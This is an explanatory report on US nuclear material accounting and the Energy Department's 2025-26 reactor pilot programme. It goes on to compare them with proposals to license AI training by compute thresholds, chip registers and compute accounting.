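The plant then adjusts its books to the 5,028 kilograms it found, which becomes the opening stock for the next year. Older documents call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is negative when staff find more than the books show, for instance after cleaning out a pipe where uranium had collected for years.

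### When a difference becomes an alarm

A difference of 12 kilograms may mean that material is missing or that the measurements were slightly wrong. To judge which is more likely, the plant estimates the standard error of the difference from the known errors of its scales, samples and instruments.

If the standard error is 6 kilograms and the plant sets its alarm at three standard errors, or 18 kilograms, a difference of 12 kilograms does not trigger it. If the errors are normally distributed, a plant that had lost nothing would still show an apparent loss of 12 kilograms or more about once in 44 inventories, and of 18 kilograms or more about once in 740. A lower alarm would catch smaller losses, but the staff would spend more time investigating measurement errors.

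The alarm can also fail to detect a real loss. If 18 kilograms were missing, the measured difference would exceed 18 kilograms and trigger the alarm about half the time. The loss would have to reach nearly 26 kilograms for the alarm to have a 90 per cent chance of going off.

The problem gets worse as a plant grows. The table assumes a fixed loss of 12 kilograms and, as in the example, a standard error of 0.03 per cent of the material received in a year.

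| Uranium-235 received in a year | Standard error | Alarm level | A 12 kg loss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 kg | 0.6 kg | 1.8 kg | 20 |
| 20,000 kg | 6 kg | 18 kg | 2 |
| 200,000 kg | 60 kg | 180 kg | 0.2 |

A loss that would be hard to miss at the smallest plant would have almost no chance of showing up in the largest plant's yearly balance. In one case, the AEC accepted that about 6 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, was unaccounted for because the plant had processed some 750 kilograms and was making that type of fuel for the first time.

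Some measurement errors grow more slowly than throughput. Random errors partly cancel, so a plant that weighs a hundred times as many batches has only about ten times the random error. But a badly calibrated scale is off by the same amount every time, so its total error grows with every batch. If the plant uses the same scale for incoming and outgoing material, much of that error cancels, because it affects additions and removals alike. Because bias can accumulate, the NRC requires plants to test their instruments against reference standards and correct any significant bias.

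Plants can also take inventory and calculate their material balance more often. Less material enters and leaves the plant in a month than in a year, so measuring those flows adds less error to each balance. But the error in measuring the stock remains, and staff may have to stop the process and clean out equipment for each inventory.

### The limits for each category

Part 74 is strictest for the material most useful in a bomb. The table gives its main limits for uranium, from the June 2026 eCFR. The last two columns show the longest interval between full inventories and the largest standard error the NRC allows.

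| Plant | Uranium-235 it handles | Interval | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 5 kg or more, enriched to at least 20% | 6 months | 0.1% of active inventory |
| Category II | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg, enriched to at least 20%; or 10 kg or more, enriched to between 10% and 20% | 9 months | 0.125% of active inventory |
| Category III | Smaller amounts, or uranium enriched to less than 10% | 12 months | 4.5 kg or 0.125% of active inventory, whichever is greater |
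| Enrichment plant making Category III uranium | Mainly uranium enriched to less than 10% | 370 days | 2.5 kg or 0.125% of active inventory, whichever is greater |

Active inventory is roughly the sum of a plant's opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, leaving out any measurement that would appear twice. In the example it is about 50,000 kilograms, so a Category III plant of that size could have a standard error of up to 62 kilograms, about ten times the 6 kilograms assumed above. Three standard errors would be about 187 kilograms of uranium-235.

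At 5 per cent enrichment, that amount would be nearly 4 tonnes of uranium, which would be hard to carry off and useless for a bomb without further enrichment. The NRC also sets, for each Category III site, a loss that the plant's statistical test must have a 90 per cent chance of detecting. In Categories I and II, a plant must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount. The fixed amount is 300 grams of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 9 kilograms for the less enriched uranium in Category II.

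The Category III rules for fuel factories begin above one "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the NRC calculates effective kilograms by multiplying the uranium's weight in kilograms by the square of its enrichment, written as a decimal. One effective kilogram is 400 kilograms of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment, or 25 kilograms at 20 per cent.

A balance every six months would reveal a theft of Category I material far too late, so plants must also monitor each stage of the process. They must have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 5 kilograms within three working days if someone could carry the material away and use it directly in a bomb, and within seven days otherwise. If a plant estimates that it has lost more than 5 kilograms, it must normally stop the work concerned until it has checked the alarm, and telephone the NRC within 24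 hours.

The person in charge of accounting must be independent of production, because a manager with a delivery to make has reasons to explain away a discrepancy. For Category I and II material, the checks must also be able to detect false records, even if two people collude on them.

The owner of a research reactor has much simpler duties. The fuel comes in sealed elements, so the owner can account for it mostly by counting them. Part 74 requires an inventory at least once a year if the licence allows more than 350 grams of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The owner must keep the results but does not have to send them to the NRC.

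For a long time, outsiders could compare the balances of different fuel plants because the NRC's *Licensed Fuel Facility Status Report* listed their inventory differences. The current overhaul of NRC rules largely leaves out Part 74. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists it under only one planned proposal, on microreactors.

### Detecting the wrong product

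An enrichment plant's accounts can balance even if the plant makes material its licence forbids. For example, 100 kilograms of uranium-235 could be in 2,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent or in 500 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent, and the accounts would show the same uranium-235 total.

The NRC therefore requires these plants to look for unauthorised production as well as missing material. They need a detection programme, independent of the production staff, that gives "high assurance" of finding three things:

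- uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more
- enough uranium enriched to 10 per cent or more to reach Category II within about a year
- any unauthorised production of less enriched uranium

A plant that discovers unauthorised production must tell the NRC within one hour. But for the first 24 hours after a new cascade (a group of linked centrifuges) starts up, a centrifuge plant doesn't have to report enrichment above the licensed level, because the level can be unsteady during startup.

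Enrichment plants must also account for natural and depleted uranium, which Part 74 does not require of fuel factories. They must measure the uranium inside the machines at least every 65 days, while the machines are running, and all other uranium on the site at least every 370 days.

An applicant must describe all this in a plan that the NRC approves. The plan must be in operation before the plant has received a total of 5 kilograms of uranium-235, or before the NRC licenses it to test or operate, whichever comes first. About 700 kilograms of natural uranium contain that much uranium-235. Accounting therefore starts before the plant has enriched anything, so nobody has to reconstruct the opening stock later.

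The 10 per cent threshold suits the Eunice plant, which is licensed to enrich uranium to just below that level. General Matter's planned HALEU plant would routinely exceed it, so the NRC would presumably have to write a different threshold into that plant's licence, based on the enrichment level it approved.

### One gram at a time

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a national database, links the accounting records of separate plants. Licensees must report every transfer of special nuclear material that contains a gram or more of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The sender must report by the end of the next working day, and the receiver within ten days of the material's arrival. These deadlines address the panel's 1967 complaint that shipments went unconfirmed for too long.

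Every domestic transfer should therefore be reported twice, once by the sender and once by the receiver. If a factory reports sending a cylinder and nobody reports receiving it, officials can start looking for it before either plant takes its next inventory. For material from abroad, the American receiver fills in both halves of the report and must independently measure the material's weight and enrichment.

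Licensees also submit material balances, usually once a year, and officials compare them with the stock expected from reported transfers. A licensee has 30 days to resolve any discrepancy the NRC identifies. The system also tracks which material is subject to promises to foreign suppliers, such as a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes.

Even a reactor owner with a few grams of nuclear material must report transfers. If someone steals a gram or more, or tries to, the licensee must tell the NRC within an hour of discovering it. The one-hour rule doesn't apply to ordinary inventory differences, because a plant would otherwise have to report every small measurement error within the hour.

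### International inspectors in the United States

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body in Vienna, uses the same balance equation to check whether a government has taken civilian material to make weapons, while the NRC uses it mainly to guard against theft from a plant.

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that a country could make a bomb. This quantity, which allows for losses in manufacturing, is 8 kilograms for plutonium or uranium-233. For uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and for uranium at lower enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium missing at Apollo came to roughly three significant quantities.

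The NRC's Category I starts at a fifth of the IAEA's figure for highly enriched uranium and at a quarter of its figure for plutonium, or 2 kilograms. The lower thresholds make sense for a regulator concerned about theft, since a thief might collect material from several places.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States does not have to, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. But countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection too. Nine months earlier, the Lumb panel had urged the government to encourage the major powers to accept inspection voluntarily.

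The US safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980. The US government gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, leaving out any with direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. A chosen plant must share design information, report its nuclear material in the required form and let inspectors check it. For private licensees, these duties are in Part 75 of the NRC's rules. Since 2009, the Additional Protocol to the agreement has also required the United States to declare some activities that do not involve nuclear material, again with an exception for national security.

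The IAEA has rarely used its right to choose. Its budget is limited, and it learns little about the spread of nuclear weapons by checking civilian uranium in a country that already has thousands of them. Inspections in the United States have been more useful for testing methods and for showing other countries that American companies can face the same demands.

### Late discoveries and undeclared plants

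Accounting detects a loss after it has happened. A Category III plant takes a full inventory once a year and has 60 days to settle the result, so missing material may not show up in the yearly balance for up to 14 months. Category I plants can detect a large loss within days, but they must still recover the material or prove that it never left. Rules outside Part 74 cover the guards, locks and vaults that prevent theft.

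A material balance also covers only recorded material. If a company acquires uranium without telling anyone, there is no opening stock to compare with a closing one, and the national database has no record of a shipment that neither side reported. Inventories at licensed plants would not have revealed the unlicensed nuclear laundry in Georgia. A register of AI chips would likewise miss chips that nobody reported.

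During the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been working on enrichment in buildings it had not declared. In response, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and made more use of environmental samples and satellite images to look for undeclared plants, for which it has no accounting records.

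## Private test reactors authorised by the Energy Department

A private company can start a reactor without an NRC licence if it builds and runs the reactor under contract to the Energy Department. Four companies did so between 4 June and 4 July 2026. They hope to sell later versions, which will need NRC licences.

### The exemption and its limit

The exemption dates from the 1954 Act. Under Section 110, titled *Exclusions from license requirement* in the U.S. Code, a company needs no licence to build or operate a facility "under contract with and for the account of" the AEC. The Energy Department has since replaced the AEC in that clause. The typical case was a contractor running a reactor at a government laboratory with government money. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 70.11, can also exempt the department's contractors from the licence for the fuel.

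When Congress split up the AEC in 1974, it limited the exemption. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*, gives the NRC authority over some of the department's reactors despite section 110. It covers new demonstration reactors that supply power to an electric utility or are run to show that the design suits commercial use. The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, a joint project of the government and the utilities, went through NRC licensing until Congress stopped funding it in 1983.

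The department can therefore have a research reactor built without an NRC licence, but not a reactor meant to demonstrate a design for commercial use. A start-up's first reactor could count as either, because the company builds it to find out whether the design works and intends to sell the design if it does.

### Executive Order 14301

President Trump decided the question for his own officials on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). He found that advanced reactors built under the department's auspices would be for research, as long as they did not produce commercial electricity. He reasoned that companies had deployed almost none of these designs in America, so testing them now would establish whether the technology was viable. On that view, section 202 does not apply.

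The president interpreted section 110 broadly. His order covers reactors over which the department has "sufficient control", including those under contract with it and for its account. The word "including" implies that the department could authorise other reactors, although section 110 mentions only the contract work. The order told the Secretary of Energy to create a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal of bringing each to criticality by 4 July 2026.

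Both readings are open to challenge. Work done "for the account of" the department would ordinarily be work it pays for, or at least work done on its behalf. In the pilot programme, the companies pay for everything from design to decommissioning, and the department pays only for its own reviews and oversight, according to POWER. The department could argue that it benefits from the research. But the more a reactor counts as the department's own under section 110, the harder it is to keep out of section 202, which covers the department's facilities, and the legal case then depends on classifying the reactor as research.

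The department and the companies have not always described the programme as research. The Department of Energy (2026) said it was for building new designs "for demonstration". Aalo Atomics, one of the four companies, said its test was a step towards selling reactors to data centres. It is convincing to call a physics experiment at almost no power research, but much less so to call a full-power prototype of a product that.

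An executive order cannot change an Act of Congress, so a court could reject the president's reading of the law. The lawsuit that Valar and Last Energy joined did not test that reading, because the case concerned the NRC's definition of a reactor.

### From contract to start-up

According to the Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the company first signs a contract, usually an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from many ordinary government purchasing rules. The contract covers matters such as the site, who owns the fuel and who pays to dismantle the reactor.

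The two sides then negotiate a safety design agreement, which sets the requirements the reactor must meet. The company can propose replacing most of the department's orders with NRC rules, industry standards or requirements it has written itself. It can also ask for exemptions, and officials aim to rule on each request within 14 days. The department accepts no substitute for two orders that let employees raise concerns and record technical disagreements.

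When the design is about half finished, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis of the possible accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit them. The final analysis covers the reactor as built and sets its operating limits. The department aims to approve each document or state its main objections within 45 days.

In the readiness review that follows, reviewers check that the company has built the approved design, that the safety equipment works and that the staff know what to do. The Secretary of Energy then approves the start-up, unless he has delegated the decision. Before that approval, the company may bring in only a small amount of nuclear material. A group of company staff and a department representative oversees the first tests, which pause at hold points that the company proposes and the department approves.

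The biggest difference from NRC licensing is that the company needs no construction permit. The department lets privately funded projects start building as early as the law permits. Military aircraft flew Valar's reactor to Utah, without its fuel, in February 2026, the same month the department approved the reactor's preliminary safety analysis. A company can therefore build most of its reactor before the department approves even that preliminary analysis. The department has the most control when the company wants to load fuel.

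The department also allows a larger accident dose than the NRC does for most research reactors. For reactors on government land, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Onsite Nuclear Facilities* keeps a guideline of 25 rem, compared with the NRC's 1 rem. The department has added a nonbinding design goal of 5 rem at the edge of the site.

### The two routes compared

| | Energy Department | NRC, for a research reactor |
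|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Contract, but no construction permit | Construction permit, after safety and environmental reviews |
| Before loading fuel | Final safety analysis, readiness review and start-up approval | Operating licence |
| Who decides | The Office of Nuclear Energy on safety, the Secretary on start-up | NRC staff, or in some cases the commissioners |
| What the public can follow | The rules, since early 2026; no stage for public comment | The application, many of the staff's questions and the final reviews |
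| Can outsiders demand a hearing? | The process includes none | Yes, if they have standing and raise a valid issue |
| Who pays | The company for the reactor, the department for its review | The company for the reactor and, if it is a commercial applicant, for the NRC's review |

Someone who lives near a proposed reactor can ask the NRC for a hearing, though the Paducah case showed that hearings are hard to get. If the Energy Department authorises the reactor instead, they would have to go to court, where, as at the NRC, they would probably have to show that the project could harm them.

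The Secretary of Energy decides whether a reactor may start, and answers to a president who has set a date for it. Each applicant gets a "Concierge Team" of officials who report directly to the Secretary and help the application along. If something obstructs the process, the Secretary's representatives on the team have the final say on how to resolve it. Congress abolished the AEC partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the pilot programme combines those roles again.

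The NRC is less independent since President Trump dismissed its former chairman, Christopher Hanson, in 2025, but it still has no reactor programme of its own to promote. NPR (2025) reported that it has only an advisory role in the pilot. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that about a dozen experts on loan from the NRC worked with about 30 from the department on 11 designs. NRC observers can also attend reviews by invitation, to prepare for a company's later licence application (American Nuclear Society, *Aalo and Antares progress on Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026).

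### Four reactors in a month

The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program on 12 August 2025. Three of them reached criticality by the president's deadline, as did a fourth reactor from a separate initiative. The dates and times in the table come from Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), POWER (2026) and World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026).

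| Reactor | Critical | Location | Power | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero-power test | Under 10 months from selection |
| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | Zero-power test, then tens of kilowatts of heat | 9 months from an empty site |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero-power test | About 9 weeks from selection |
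| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero-power test | Under 8 months from breaking ground |

World Nuclear News gives 1 July for Unity. The times in the last column start from different points, so they don't show which company was fastest. Deployable Energy had been working on its reactor for much longer than nine weeks, since it had applied unsuccessfully to the pilot programme in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE approves startup’s preliminary safety analysis for test microreactor* (2026). The department accepted it into the programme's successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, in April 2026. Aalo broke ground for its wider project in August 2025, more than ten months before criticality, and its figure of eight months appears to cover only the test reactor.

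The department announced that it had exceeded the president's goal. It did exceed the number of reactors he had asked for, but he had also asked for the programme to be outside the national laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) described Ward 250 as the first reactor it had authorised outside a national laboratory. Aalo's site is at the Idaho laboratory's border, and the other two reactors were at the laboratory itself.

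All four companies began with zero-power tests, in which the reactor is critical, meaning its chain reaction sustains itself, but produces almost no heat. A reactor producing one watt splits about 31 billion atoms a second and is as critical as one producing 30 megawatts. The test shows whether the designers correctly calculated how the neutrons behave, but it cannot show whether the cooling system can carry away the heat of full power or whether the materials will survive years of radiation.

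Aalo is using its reactor to calibrate the control rods and measure how reliably they can stop the reaction. It plans to test its coolant, liquid sodium, in a separate full-size machine without nuclear fuel. Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1, which it hopes to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

Ward 250, Valar's 100-kilowatt reactor, was producing tens of kilowatts of heat by late June, according to Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). Oklo's Groves-1 reactor in Texas reached criticality on 5 August. Nuclear Engineering International gives its design power as 15 megawatts of heat. On 12 November, Oklo announced that the Energy Department had cleared the reactor's final hold point, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026).

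### Speed and learning from hardware

Supporters of the route think companies learn more by building small reactors than by spending years on paper designs. "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever," Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company is not in the programme, told NPR in the report Michigan Public carried. He hopes the tests will show whether the reactors make economic sense and whether anyone wants to buy them.

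Building and testing a reactor can also expose mistakes that reviewers miss. As Aalo's staff loaded fuel, they compared the neutron counts with their model's predictions, which could have revealed an error in the model before the reactor ran at power. Commercial applicants who want to use results like these under the NRC's October rule must show that the earlier work meets NRC rules and account for any design changes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, aims to review new designs in about 18 months and repeat designs in about 12, according to Freedom Bunker. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an earlier small reactor design by NuScale.

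It is harder to say how much of the speed came from avoiding the NRC. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction has started. Valar and Aalo built theirs in nine months or less, so they saved time on construction too. Lighter rules may have sped up construction, but a reactor for a zero-power test also needs much less equipment than a working plant like Hermes.

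### Independence and transparency

The department rewrote its safety orders for the programme in the autumn and winter of 2025 and shared them with the companies but not the public. This was legal because the department's orders, unlike federal regulations, don't require public comment. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of them and found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They reduced the material on security from more than 500 pages to 23. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department said in February that the orders were now on its website, after NPR had formally requested their release.

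Some of the changes to the safety rules were substantial. Officials removed the principle that operators must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when doses are below the legal limit. They also dropped the requirement to make a named engineer responsible for each critical safety system. The old rules let operators discharge radioactive material into public sewers only in a few exceptional cases, while the new rules say only that they should avoid it.

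The department said the old requirements were unnecessary and that it had not compromised safety. Huff agreed that the principle on doses deserved another look, because regulators had often applied it too strictly, but she wanted a public debate about the environmental changes. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, worried more about security, since several of the designs use more highly enriched fuel that thieves might want. Hanson doubted that the shorter rules would speed up reviews, because companies would be less sure how to comply.

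The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours new reactors, warned in *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* that the deadline would put extraordinary pressure on the department's reviewers to approve a design even if it needed more work.

The successful start-ups don't refute that warning. A zero-power reactor builds up little radioactive material, so four safe tests are weak evidence of how well the department would judge a larger reactor running for months. Seven of the ten companies in the pilot missed the July date. Reviewers may have delayed some of them, which would count in the department's favour, or the companies may not have been ready. The department could make its reviews more credible by publishing them, with secret or commercially sensitive details removed, so that outsiders could see what its staff had questioned.

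### What still needs an NRC licence

A company that wants to sell electricity from a commercial reactor still needs an NRC licence, even if it has tested the same design under the department's authority. Last Energy's pilot reactor in Texas has the same full-size core as the commercial reactor that the company has asked the NRC to license. Aalo will need a licence for its commercial plant, which combines five reactors to produce 50 megawatts of electricity.

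The boundary is less clear for Aalo's next reactor in Idaho, which the company plans to use in 2027 to supply 10 megawatts of electricity to a data centre on the same site. The president's finding covers only reactors that do not produce commercial electricity. If Aalo owns the data centre, it might argue that it is not selling the electricity, but customers could still be paying for computing that depends on the reactor. The plan also looks much more like a commercial demonstration than a zero-power test does, so the case for applying section 202 would be stronger.

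The contract route could also extend to enrichment. Besides reactors, Section 110 exempts the separation of special nuclear material for the department, and the Launch Pad accepts enrichment projects. The department selected General Matter as one of the first four Launch Pad companies in April 2026, according to POWER (2026). The company still applied to the NRC in September for a licence for its commercial plant at Paducah.

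## What an AI training licence would measure and count

A uranium licence sets limits in kilograms and in per cent enrichment, and inspectors can check both by weighing the material and testing a sample. An AI training licence would also need a quantity that inspectors could check. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Specialised chips do nearly all of this arithmetic in the largest training runs, so the proposals also include ways to track the chips.

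### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Both start from a scarce input, mined uranium or factory-made chips, and need an expensive site and a long process to turn it into a product that can be useful or dangerous. A large cluster of chips is also fairly easy to find because it uses a lot of power, and its owner can keep other people from using it. Neither is true of data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

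Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on one company. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors.

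*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) turned the comparison into a plan for regulators. It proposed that companies tell the government before a very large training run and that auditors receive regular reports on how the biggest data centres use their chips. A company that refused would not be allowed to build up a large stock of advanced chips. Belfield expected such rules to affect only five to ten companies, because nobody else could afford the hardware. He also accepted that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended the need for huge clusters.

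### Where the comparison breaks

In this comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, but the chips process data instead of uranium. Sastry and his co-authors acknowledged that this makes the comparison inexact. It also causes a serious problem for accounting. Uranium is still there after enrichment, as product or tails, so an inspector can weigh it months later and compare the result with the books. A training run doesn't use up the chips, so an inspector who counts 100,000 of them before a run and 100,000 afterwards can't tell from those counts what the chips did in between.

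Chips also give off no radiation, so customs officers can't find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. Inspectors can't use radiation readings to confirm what a chip has been doing, as they can to confirm what a sealed container of uranium holds.

Enriched uranium has few uses, and its enrichment level indicates fairly well which are possible. By contrast, the same AI chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Even if an inspector knows that a company trained a model and how much compute it used, the amount of compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers often find that out by testing the model after training.

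The most important difference is that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Even with Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to build a plant and enrich uranium. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can skip the training. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel and thought a person with moderate expertise could use published weights. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a register of large clusters would miss some copies. A training licence would therefore have to work before the weights got out, because the regulator couldn't recall them as the AEC could recall its uranium.

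### Compute thresholds

Every reactor needs a licence, even the 5-watt one at Texas A&M. An equally broad rule for AI would cover students training small models on their own computers, and no government has proposed one. Existing AI laws apply above a threshold of training compute.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. A California law of September 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Both laws attach duties such as assessing and reporting risks, but neither requires a company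 to get permission to train.

An illustrative example shows how large these numbers are. Suppose each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A cluster of 100,000 such chips delivers 4×10^19 FLOP per second. A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP would then take

5×10^26 ÷ 4×10^19 = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

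The run would pass the European threshold on the third day and the Californian one after four weeks. Belfield uses a figure of about 2×10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The same cluster could do that much computation in six days.

These thresholds have no physical basis comparable to criticality. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training above a specific amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP and the highest, in two proposals, is 10^27, a thousand times as much.

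### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If they cut the compute needed to, say, a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years, well below the Californian threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall in response depends on its purpose. Belfield wanted it to rise so that it would keep covering only the few most advanced models. Koopmanschap and Barten wanted to keep covering models above a given level of danger, which means lowering it. The second aim is closer to nuclear law, which still regulates bomb-grade uranium when it becomes cheaper to make. But a lower threshold covers more companies and smaller sites, which are harder to find.

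A developer can also spread training over several data centres. A threshold that applied to each building would miss such a run, so it has to apply to the total compute used to train each model, as it does in the European and Californian laws. An inspector at one site would still see only part of that total. Several owners could contribute chips to a single run, and each might use only a small share of its stock.

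The third weakness is that developers keep improving a model after the main training run. They may train it further on specialist data or reward it for solving problems, often with much less compute than the original training. Uranium enrichment is similar, since making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, but the NRC can cap the enrichment level, which instruments can measure. AI regulators have no equally reliable measure of capability.

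California's law counts further training towards the total. One of the treaty proposals would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training added to an existing model, a tenth of its limit for training a new model. The cluster in the example could reach that limit in 42 minutes. Neither approach counts improvements that involve no training, such as connecting a model to new software tools or letting it work longer on each answer.

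### The chip-hour account

A regulator can easily apply a threshold to a training run that a company declares. To rule out an undeclared run, the regulator would need to know what the rest of the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator declares its work and lets the regulator verify it, for instance by rerunning parts of it. The regulator then subtracts the verified work from the total the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the operator has shown that it didn't carry one out.

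The remainder serves the same purpose as the inventory difference at a uranium plant. But unused computing time can't be stored, so an inspector has no closing stock to measure and must rely on records or sensor readings made while the chips were running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting active chip-hours, each being one chip working for one hour. Ideally, the declared uses would explain all of them, and for a large fleet they would have to come close. In an illustrative fleet, one million chips, each delivering 4×10^14 FLOP per second, can do about 1.26×10^28 FLOP in a year. If the operator can't explain 1 per cent of that, the gap is about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, which is more than a 10^26 threshold. The gap could represent 10,000 chips that spent the whole year on a hidden run, or many harmless jobs that nobody recorded.

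The table applies both examples to several amounts of training compute.

| Training compute | Source of the figure | Time on 100,000 chips | Share of a year's use of one million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Lowest ban in the treaty proposals | 7 hours | 0.008% |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 3 days | 0.08% |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law | 29 days | 0.8% |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Illustrative training run | 145 days | 4% |
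| 10^27 FLOP | Highest ban in the treaty proposals | 289 days | 8% |

Uranium plants can achieve this kind of precision. If a compute account were as accurate as the plant's books in the earlier example, with a standard error of 0.03 per cent, an alarm set at three standard errors would go off at a gap of about 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

Compute is much harder to measure this precisely. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum speed that it reaches, ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. A regulator who knows only that a chip was active for an hour can't estimate to within a factor of ten how much work it did. The total also depends on which operations are counted. Developers often make chips repeat some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which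 the chips did 1.5×10^25.

The same proportion in a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would leave a gap of 2.5×10^26 FLOP. A company might appear to have hidden a second run when it hadn't, or could blame repeated calculations for a run it had hidden. A licence would have to specify whether it counts the operations the training needs or those the chips perform, and the regulator would need a way to check the difference.

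The account also gets less useful as the number of chips grows, just as a uranium account does at a large plant. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI. If each chip performed like those in the example, 1 per cent of a year's use would be about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, enough for 25 runs at the Californian threshold.

### Registering the chips

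A regulator can't account for chips it doesn't know about, so seven of the eight treaty proposals include a register of where AI chips are, and six would track them from the factory. A government could probably register new chips without much difficulty, because so few factories can make them, but chips already sold would be harder to register.

Epoch used public information to link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified house only about 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records and permits could trace more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the owners of roughly a million chips would still be unknown after further work.

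Satellites can help find large sites. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs big cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building that size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

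Because of those limits, a training run could exceed even today's thresholds undetected. At the speed assumed in the examples, 10,000 chips would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 289 days. A site that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably pick out, and its owner could make it harder to find by disguising the building. American officials had much the same difficulty with small centrifuge plants in the 1960s.

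### Logs and random checks

The idea of verifying training from records on the chips goes back at least to 2023, when Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* combined three measures.

The chip's built-in software, or firmware, would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, at random times so that the owner couldn't swap in something harmless just beforehand. The inspector would get a hash of the snapshot, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector would check that the training described in the transcript produces the snapshot. Governments would track who owns the chips, so that inspectors could choose some at random and examine them for snapshots and signs of tampering.

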